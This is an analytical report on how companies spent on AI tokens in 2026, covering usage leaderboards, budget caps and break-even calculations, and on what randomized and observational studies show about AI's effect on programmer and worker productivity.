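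American finance chiefs expected AI to reduce jobs by less than 0.4% in 2026. A loss that small would be very hard to see in national totals, which can move by more than that in a year for ordinary reasons. France's Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption remains modest. The evidence is good enough to rule out a sudden collapse in office employment, but not to tell a small loss from a small gain.

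Employment records contain almost no information about motive. If a company doesn't replace a departing clerk, its payroll looks the same whether a careful trial showed that AI could do the work, the chief executive panicked at a rival's announcement, or sales were weak. Dates would help a little, because researchers could check whether companies stop hiring soon after a competitor announces an AI program or only after their own system starts working. A hiring freeze soon after the announcement would suggest that the competitor influenced the decision, but the company might have calculated that it needed to cut costs to keep its customers.

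## Spending and usage records: how companies came to buy so many tokens

Spending and usage records reveal more about a company's motives than payrolls do, because they show what it encouraged its staff to do, what it paid for AI and how it reacted to the bill. In early 2026, employees at several large technology companies competed to use the most tokens, often with encouragement from management. By the summer, those companies were closing leaderboards and limiting usage. These cases made "tokenmaxxing" famous, but most companies spent far less.

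### Ranking employees by token use

Meta told its employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Meta's performance reviews depended partly on how much AI people used, which is not the same as impact.

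One Meta employee then built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period, Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion. The leaderboard closed in April, two days after The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down voluntarily. The company kept a separate official dashboard for its software engineers.

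Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million, for a total of more than $1.4 million. At that price, the whole company's tokens would have cost $300 million. The real bill was probably much lower, because agents mostly reread cached text, which is billed at a steep discount. In late September, a sample of businesses tracked by the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp paid Anthropic an average of $0.73 per million tokens. At that rate, the top user's tokens would have cost about $205,000 and the whole company's about $44 million, or $515 per employee.

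Some executives wanted even more usage. In March, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay on top of their salary. Days later, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth, but he didn't explain why half was the right amount. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Bosworth's advice was to keep spending without a limit.

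These executives had their own reasons to promote AI use. Nvidia sells more chips when companies use more tokens, as The Next Web's *Rising costs of the token consumption race* points out. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had invested heavily in the technology they were urging their staff to use, according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). The executives' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of why an insurer or a retailer would buy tokens.

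### Why rewarding token use invites waste

Roytburg connects the leaderboards with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before a company ranks employees by token use, a developer who uses many tokens has probably given AI a lot of real work, so the count is a rough sign of adoption. Once rank matters, a developer can also climb by leaving an agent running overnight on a pointless task, since this takes less effort than finding useful work for it and the company pays for the tokens. The count then reflects the desire to rank highly as much as good use of AI.

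Some employees at Meta and Amazon ran AI tools to raise their usage counts. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some at Meta left agents running for hours. Amazon wanted four in five of its developers to use AI every week, and some employees automated trivial tasks to increase their counts, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Amazon said the counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they worried managers were watching the counts anyway. Some Amazon employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the leaderboard, including one whose managers had said the employee wasn't using AI enough.

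Amazon shut down its leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29, according to the Miami Herald. The company announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. A spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* instead called it an unapproved test version that employees had built. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that padded token use had raised costs. His account is the most convincing of the three, because he admits a mistake and his explanation matches what employees said.

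Companies also paid for waste unrelated to rankings. At the consulting firm Accenture, people used large numbers of tokens to turn PDF files into presentation slides, according to leaked audio described in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026). Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 in one weekend because his account refilled automatically while he was coding, sometimes from his phone at dinner. He said in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that much of the waste came from choosing the wrong model and from conversations that drifted off course.

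Companies have a reasonable argument for rewarding usage at first. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticized Amazon's leaderboard but also said that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. However, when employees pad their usage, the company learns less from the early records. If half the tokens in a department come from idle agents, managers can't tell from the counts where AI is useful.

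Amazon replaced the token ranking with "normalized deployments", which measures AI-assisted code that the company puts into use. This measure is closer to what Amazon wants, although developers could still inflate it by splitting one change into several. Airbnb's technology chief, Ahmad Al-Dahle, wrote that his team tracked output and quality instead of tokens and that "usage took care of itself" (quoted in IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t*, 2026).

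### Budgets that ran out early

Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April, after ranking engineers on leaderboards and encouraging them to use AI tools as much as possible, Fortune (2026) reported. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said he was "back to the drawing board", according to Bratton, in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*. Bratton writes that the full-year AI budget ran out, while Quartz (2026), citing Business Insider, refers only to the budget for Claude Code.

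In May, Uber's operations chief, Andrew Macdonald, said the company would have to start weighing token costs against headcount, according to the engineering institution IET. By early June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer who used two tools could therefore spend $3,000 a month, although some later accounts, including Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, describe the cap as a limit on each employee's total. The cap still allowed heavy use. If all of Uber's roughly 5,000 engineers reached the limit on one tool every month, the company would pay $90 million a year.

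Microsoft withdrew most of its Claude Code licenses, partly because of cost, according to a report by The Verge cited in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026). The Miami Herald says the cuts affected the Experiences and Devices division. But The Decoder's *One company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month* says the decision was also strategic. Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and might have moved its staff to it even if Claude Code had been worth the money. In August, Landymore's *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (2026) reported that one Microsoft employee spent $28,000 on AI tools in 28 days before the company restricted usage.

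Other companies also pulled back. The language-learning company Duolingo said it had stopped evaluating AI use in performance reviews, and the software company ServiceNow had reportedly spent its annual AI budget early, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies were paying for AI twice, once with money and again with the proprietary data they gave AI providers, ABC News reported. His warning also promoted Microsoft's own approach.

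Accenture went much further in October, limiting many employees to $29 a month on Claude, although some had been spending up to $1,000 (Cox, 2026, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*). The limit comes to $348 a year, roughly what the typical American company in the CFO Survey expected to spend on AI per employee.

### The company that spent $500 million in a month

The most famous story of overspending comes from a single anonymous source. On May 28, Axios reported that an AI consultant said an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in one month because it hadn't limited employees' use of Claude.

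Other outlets later named Amazon. An article listed on Ground News' *Amazon Is the Latest Tech Giant to Face the Consequences* speculated that Amazon was the client, apparently because the story appeared in the same week as the news about Amazon's leaderboard. In June, Fortune (2026) described the company only as a consultant's client. But in July, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *'You just hired a million bad employees'* that Amazon had "famously disclosed" a $500 million loss in one month. A month later he wrote that Amazon had "reportedly" spent that amount. Neither article identifies a statement by Amazon, so the attribution appears to be a guess that was later repeated as fact.

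The amount itself is doubtful. Gizmodo thought it was hard to believe and noted that the Wall Street Journal had found nothing as extreme. The Journal's example was a financial institution whose employees used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a month.

The amount also looks improbable compared with AI developers' revenue. In May, Luria put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. A $500 million bill would have been almost 9% of the monthly figure, and an even larger share of Anthropic's revenue alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta, one of the heaviest users, accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business. The consultant may have multiplied a token count by the full list price, a method that would give Meta a $300 million bill for its 60 trillion tokens. The story isn't reliable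 enough to support conclusions about how companies spend.

### How many companies spent heavily

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* covers many more companies, using card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses. It put the heaviest buyers' monthly AI spending at $7,449 per employee, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of about $7,500. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* reported rounded July figures from the same index.

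| AI spending per employee per month | First figures (by June 2026) | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms paying for AI | $7,449 | $7,400 | $8,568 | $9,568 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $650 | $740 | $813 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $11.95 | $14.74 | $15.70 |

To calculate these amounts, Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the items on receipts and bills. It ranks the firms that pay for AI by their AI spending per employee and takes the median within each group, so half of the top 1% spend more per employee than the figure shown. In September, Ramp's data covered more than 85,000 businesses, 55.9% of which paid for AI, so the top 1% was roughly 475 firms.

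High spending per employee doesn't necessarily mean that employees use many tokens. An eight-person start-up that pays $60,000 a month for the models behind its product spends $7,500 per employee each month, even if its staff never use AI themselves. Those tokens are a cost of serving customers, and the start-up can use its sales to judge whether they are worth buying.

Small firms and firms backed by venture capital spend the most on AI per employee. Among firms paying for AI, the median monthly spend per employee was $76 at venture-backed businesses and $7 at those owned by private equity, according to TechInformed. It was $23 at businesses with fewer than 25 employees and $3 at those with 100 or more.

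Ramp's customers aren't typical either. About 56% paid for AI, while only 22% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey said they used it. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though. On the other hand, Ramp's data leave out free tools and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

The cost of tokens quickly became a concern on larger companies' earnings calls. WIRED's *‘Pretty Crazy’ Token Usage Is Testing Bosses’ Bet on AI* reviewed transcripts from April and May 2026 and found that about 300 companies had discussed AI tokens with analysts or investors. In the same months of 2025, 93 companies had mentioned "token", and some of those may have meant cryptocurrency, so the real increase could have been larger. The 300 were a small fraction of the thousands of companies that held calls. The legal blog post *Earnings & Risk Factors* (2026) noted that by July, analysts were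 asking some companies about returns as well as token costs.

A mention on a call doesn't always mean that a company has overspent. The software company 8×8 told WIRED that it had saved about $5 million a year by canceling other software and educational tools, in part because Claude could do similar things, and that its Claude bill was well below those savings. Like Jensen Huang, the clothing brand Baseball Lifestyle 101 set a spending target, telling about 50 managers to spend the equivalent of 20% of their salaries on tokens. The company said Claude had helped it win a $1 million order by detecting that a retailer was running out of some sizes.

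### Were the famous cases unusual?

In *TokenBudgeting*, SemiAnalysis concluded that press reports had exaggerated the problem (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). Its researchers spoke to more than 50 business customers, some at an industry conference. They attributed the trouble at Meta and Uber to poor incentives and lax oversight that they did not find elsewhere. Many technologically advanced Fortune 500 companies spent well under $2,000 per employee a year.

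Most of the companies limited spending, but the limits varied widely. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, a pharmaceutical company $500, and Workday and Stripe about $2,000. A cybersecurity company set soft limits of $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, and managers talked to anyone who exceeded them instead of cutting off access. One airline set each project's token budget as a share of the revenue it expected from the project. At many of the companies, most employees didn't come close to their limits, but some of the aerospace manufacturer's heaviest users spent their monthly $250 in four days.

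These interviews make it hard to treat Meta or Uber as typical, but the companies weren't a random sample, and people at an AI conference are likely to favor AI. SemiAnalysis also sells investors a model of the token market, in which it forecasts strong growth. And it found that budgets had become normal, which suggests that many companies had at least worried about runaway costs.

In *The Pulse*, Gergely reported another set of interviews, with people at 15 businesses ranging from a seed-stage start-up to companies with over 10,000 employees. At one financial technology company, some developers spent $500 a day on Claude Code, and managers rated them on how well they used AI. A games studio, by contrast, hadn't rolled out Claude Code because it considered $200 a month per developer too expensive. Neither set of interviews can show how common tokenmaxxing was. Together, they suggest that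 poor incentives existed outside the famous companies but were not the norm.

### How much extra output pays for the tokens?

A company breaks even on AI when the extra output is worth as much as the AI costs. If a worker's output is worth what the worker costs the company, the break-even gain is

yearly AI spending per worker / yearly cost of the worker.

Ramp's figure of about $7,500 a month comes to about $90,000 a year. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year including benefits, the company needs 30% more output from that engineer to break even. A company that spends $300 a year on AI for an employee who costs $100,000 needs only 0.3% more, or about seven extra minutes of useful work in a 40-hour week. The table assumes every engineer costs $300,000, except in Jensen Huang's example.

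| Spending level | AI cost per year | Worker's cost per year | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company | $300 | $100,000 | 0.3% |
| $250 a month, the top of Anthropic's average range for Claude Code | $3,000 | $300,000 | 1% |
| Uber's cap for one tool | $18,000 | $300,000 | 6% |
| Ramp's top 1%, first figures | $90,000 | $300,000 | 30% |
| Ramp's top 1%, September | $115,000 | $300,000 | 38% |
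| Jensen Huang's example | $250,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

The calculation is the same if the company uses the gain to employ fewer people. If each engineer produces 30% more, 7.7 engineers can do the work of ten. The company saves 2.3 salaries, or about $692,000, and spends that much on AI for the remaining engineers.

The extra output must also be as valuable as the rest. If customers value the new features only half as much as the existing ones, an engineer must produce 60% more to justify $90,000. The threshold is lower when engineers bring in more than they cost. If each one generates $450,000, a gain of 20% is enough.

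Even a company that passes this test may be buying too many tokens. Suppose the first $10,000 of AI raises an engineer's output by 20%, worth $60,000, and the next $80,000 raises it by another 12 percentage points, worth $36,000. The total gain of 32% is above the 30% threshold, but the company loses $44,000 on the last $80,000. It would do better to cap spending at $10,000. A cap set too low also costs money, because it limits people who use AI well. An Accenture consultant who costs $150,000 a year and spends $1,000 a month on Claude needs to be only 8% more productive to cover that spending.

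Typical companies therefore need only small gains to justify their spending on tokens, while the heaviest buyers need gains that would be remarkable for any business tool. If Bosworth's engineer was five times as productive for twice the cost, the tokens were a bargain. But Bosworth was describing his best engineer, and coding experiments give a better idea of what others can expect.

### Fear, learning or a bad forecast?

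A company can run out of budget simply because it misjudged how much its staff would use AI. Willison (2026) found Uber's overrun unsurprising, because the company would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The Information reported that Anthropic's shift to charging by token use also caught many companies unprepared.

Growth at the rates companies described would have exceeded most budgets. Two companies told Gergely that their token spending had risen about tenfold in six months, or about 47% a month. A company that spent $1 million in December and whose spending then grew at that rate would spend $11.4 million from January to April. A $12 million budget for the year, which assumed no growth, would run out in the first days of May. A budget three times as large would run out in July.

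Most overruns before the 2026 surge seem to have been much smaller. In an IDC survey of organizations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa, 61% exceeded their 2025 budget for cloud AI, but 83% of those overruns were below 15%. Only about one organization in ten overspent by 15% or more. The companies in the headlines had unusually large overruns, and some helped cause them. Uber, for example, ranked its engineers by how much they used coding agents, though it couldn't have predicted how good the agents would become.

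Some companies were spending heavily to learn what AI tools could do. A software company with about 2,000 employees told Gergely that it planned to try whatever models made sense, report spending and results monthly, and adjust when spending rose but results didn't. About half of the respondents' companies had decided to let spending rise for now and were starting to measure its effects. Many of them had considered cheaper models or caps but thought it wrong to cut costs before they knew what the best tools could do. Wanting to learn this is a sound reason to overspend for a while, as long as the company acts on what it measures.

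The clearest testimony for FOMO also comes from Gergely's interviews. An engineering director at a company with more than 10,000 employees said the company was using expensive settings for trivial tasks and that its leaders had dismissed warnings about the cost. In the director's view, "fear of missing out and not wanting to fall behind" outweighed controlling costs. This fits the report's definition fairly well, since it combines worry about rivals with indifference to cost, but it is one anonymous manager's interpretation of senior executives' motives. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* also argues that companies feared being left behind more than a poor return, but it offers no data on motives.

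Other cases look more like enthusiasm. The head of engineering at an online retailer told Gergely that the chief executive was "AI-pilled and won't let us slow down", a remark with no reference to competitors. The leaderboards that employees built at Meta and Amazon don't prove that top executives were afraid.

A forecasting error explains why the bills surprised companies, but not why some had rewarded usage. Usage leaderboards could reflect either fear of missing out or a clumsy attempt to encourage learning.

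### Total spending after the retreat

Companies that had encouraged tokenmaxxing changed course within months, which counts against the idea that fear of rivals made them ignore all bad news. However, they seem to have reacted mainly to their bills, not to measured returns, and even a company that bought AI without estimating its value will notice when the budget runs out. The quick reversal also resembles the end of an informational cascade, in which a little public evidence can change many companies' decisions. But most of these companies received unexpectedly large bills at about the same time, so they could have changed course together without copying each other.

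Uber reduced its AI costs without reducing its use of AI. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reported in August that the company had limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens and showed engineers the running cost of each session. It also kept text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, rereading 400,000 tokens costs $3.20 without the cache and 8 cents with it. Uber's technology chief also credited experiments with open-weight models, which companies can run without paying the original developer for each token.

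Some companies did not cut their token spending. One executive told Lichtenberg that the company had increased its spending on tokens from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and that it wasn't "throttling back" because it wanted people to keep using AI.

In Ramp's data, spending by the heaviest buyers was flat in early summer and then rose by 29% between July and September. Spending by the median firm rose by 31% over the same two months. Among businesses that use Ramp's software to track their tokens, total token spending was 8.9% higher in the week ending October 23 than four weeks earlier. The number of tokens rose by 37.1%, while the average price per token from OpenAI and Anthropic fell by about a quarter. If spending kept growing at that rate for a year, it would roughly triple, but a comparison of two weeks is a weak basis for a forecast.

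Growth may nonetheless have slowed. Ramp reported that businesses' average monthly token spending rose thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month. The autumn figure comes from a different sample, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. AI's share of all business spending on Ramp, excluding payroll, also fell from 5.96% in August to 5.77% in September.

At the end of June, Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's token sales would keep growing despite caps. Ramp's autumn data support that prediction so far, at least for the mostly smaller, technology-minded businesses it covers. Rising purchases don't show that the earlier spending was wise, since companies could still be following one another. But lower prices and better models also gave them reasons to buy more in the autumn than in the spring, whatever their rivals did.

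## Experiments and output records: how much AI adds to productivity

At current spending levels, AI has to raise a worker's output by about 0.3% to cover its cost at a typical company, but by 30% or more at the heaviest buyers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most studies found gains of 15% to 50% on the tasks they measured. The gains are smaller in finished products and smaller still in company accounts.

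### Early experiments

The best-known study outside programming is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with similar agents who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, which agents could use or ignore. Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by about 15% on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. The assistant was trained on the best agents' past conversations, so its suggestions added little to what they already knew.

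Early trials with programmers tested GitHub Copilot when it could only suggest the next lines of code. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes several of them. In one, developers with Copilot were about 56% more productive at writing a small web server, a much simpler task than changing a company's existing software. Field trials then gave Copilot to a random selection of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 46%. By separate estimates, weekly pull requests rose 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and, if they accept it, "merge" into the product. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for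 most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

The nonprofit METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too.

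The study covered only sixteen people working on code they knew thoroughly, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI would affect a new employee or work on an unfamiliar program. The gap between what the participants believed and what was measured matters more widely, because it casts doubt on the productivity gains that executives and their staff report in surveys.

### When developers won't work without AI

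METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

The researchers consider these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

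Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on five of them and nothing on the others. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the average over the remaining seven falls to 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't tell by how much.

Agents also made time hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so the finished work was different. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

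METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay for participants, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Each has a drawback. For example, fixed tasks are less realistic, and even fewer people would agree to work without AI for a whole trial.

A company setting its budget can avoid the problem because it doesn't need a group without AI. It could randomly assign teams a limit of $200 or $2,000 per developer per month, then compare what they finish. Few developers would refuse to take part, and the company would learn whether the extra $1,800 was worth spending.

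### Coding agents at work

The largest studies of coding agents so far compare what people did after adopting agents with an estimate of what they would have done without them. These studies don't assign the agents at random.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) measured the effect of coding agents on output at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, the same study that found engineers trying agents when their peers did. They followed active engineers who were using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in the week of January 5, 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% range of 14.5% to 33.7%. When they repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025,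 they found no significant effect, as expected. All these engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from agents over earlier AI tools.

The gain did not clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of open-source projects found that the gain from the coding tool Cursor disappeared by the third month.

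Output also rose with use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of this may reflect the kind of work they had, since engineers with many small coding jobs in a week have more occasions to use an agent and more pull requests to merge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore call the result an association. They also acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they estimated a larger gain for GitHub's agent (24.9%) than for Claude Code (11.4%).

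Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers store their code, using data up to December 2025. They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI in the same year may be using it privately, which would make the measured effect too small. Their main measure was commits, the individual code changes that a developer saves. Tools that complete lines of code raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

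In those percentages, a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 50 to 60, the average increase is 110%, but their combined output rises by only 24%. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter and by 217% among the least active. An employer should expect an increase closer to 62%.

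### How quickly a trial goes out of date

METR's first trial tested the models of early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how much models had improved by November 2026. They use a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

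Progress on this scale can reverse the result of a trial. A model from early 2025 would usually have failed at a programming job that takes a person six hours, so the developer would have spent time writing instructions, reading bad code and starting again. With a model that usually succeeds, the developer only has to check the code. The 19% slowdown is therefore not a reason to refuse a purchase now, and a gain from 2023 doesn't show how much a purchase now would help.

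A capability score can't replace a trial, though, because tasks with checkable answers are neater than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when evaluators judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In the November tests, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

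The exact number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

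Some very large gains do occur in real work. The research organization Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent and had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimates for a single contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours. OpenAI's engineers are among the most skilled users of these tools, so such days are probably rarer at other companies.

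### How a large saving becomes a small one

Suppose an employee spends a quarter of a 40-hour week drafting documents, and AI cuts the drafting time by 40%. The gain shrinks in four steps:

1. **The task's share of the job.** Drafting takes 10 hours, so AI saves 4 hours, or 10% of the week.
2. **Review and rework.** If the employee and colleagues spend an extra 1.5 hours checking and correcting the drafts, the saving falls to 2.5 hours, or 6.25% of the week.
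3. **Bottlenecks.** In those hours the employee could produce about 6.7% more of the usual work. But if the legal department must approve every document and can handle only 3% more, finished output rises by 3%.
4. **Demand.** If customers value the extra documents half as much as the others, the company gains 1.5%.

The company can avoid some of these losses by moving the employee's spare hours to the legal department, or by hiring fewer people to save money instead of producing more. But it has to choose to do one of these, since faster drafting alone leaves it with a queue of documents.

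Software production shows the same shrinkage. Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of all three generations of tools.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
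| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The drop from 17.3 to 2.8 is partly due to how output is measured, because AI can write long code that does no more than short code. The drop from 2.5 to 1.3 is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready. The estimate for releases comes from a smaller group, because most developers in the sample had published none in the weeks before they adopted AI.

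They summarize this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the scarcer input alone determines output. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the later stages, both relative to their levels before AI. If the two matter equally, output relative to its old level is

[(*C*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2]^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the company also adds 10% more human effort at the later stages, the maximum gain rises to 39%. Once code is plentiful, a company therefore gains more from adding a good reviewer than from buying more tokens.

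Better models may ease the review bottleneck by writing code that needs less review, or by doing the review. The clearest sign of this comes from Anthropic, which uses its own models very heavily and is unusual in having staff who build the tools they use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR's evaluators tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

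Limited demand is harder to overcome. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including the app stores run by Apple and Google. Releases have increased since mid-2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's store and little change on SourceForge, a software download site. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them don't reach even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

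### Token spending and finished work

Companies that sell software for tracking engineering teams have compared token use with output. They have a financial interest in the results, because customers who worry about waste may buy their software to measure it.

Jellyfish ranked developers by their spending on tokens in the first quarter of 2026. The lowest fifth spent about $3 each and merged 11 pull requests on average, while the highest fifth spent $1,822 each and merged 23. Jellyfish emphasizes that the token cost per pull request was $0.28 in the lowest fifth and $89.32 in the highest.

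That comparison leaves out salaries, so it probably understates the value of the tokens. The heavy users spent about $1,819 more and merged 12 more pull requests, or roughly $152 for each extra one. An engineer who costs $300,000 a year costs $75,000 a quarter, which is over $3,000 per pull request even for someone who merges 23. If the tokens caused only one of the 12 extra pull requests, and it was as useful as the others, they would still have paid for themselves. But productive developers may use more tokens because they do more work, so the tokens might have caused none of the difference.

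The average also doesn't show how much the most expensive users spend. In a later report, Jellyfish found that by March 2026 some people were spending more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns. It said that spending and output were no longer closely linked once companies moved from chat assistants to long-running agents.

More output can also bring more faults. Faros AI's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) used records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As AI use grew, developers completed 34% more tasks, but bugs per developer rose by 54% and the median review took five times as long. If both percentages are per developer, bugs per task rose by about 15%. The longer reviews fit Demirer and colleagues' account, in which human work after the coding stage limits overall output. The records don't show how serious the bugs were, or what else changed at those companies.

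What all these studies choose to count affects their results. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. They concluded that the tools can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### What company accounts show

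Companies' financial accounts reflect all the gains lost between a faster task and a sale, so they come closest to showing whether AI benefits a company. But successful companies can also afford more AI, so simply comparing companies that adopt it with those that don't is misleading.

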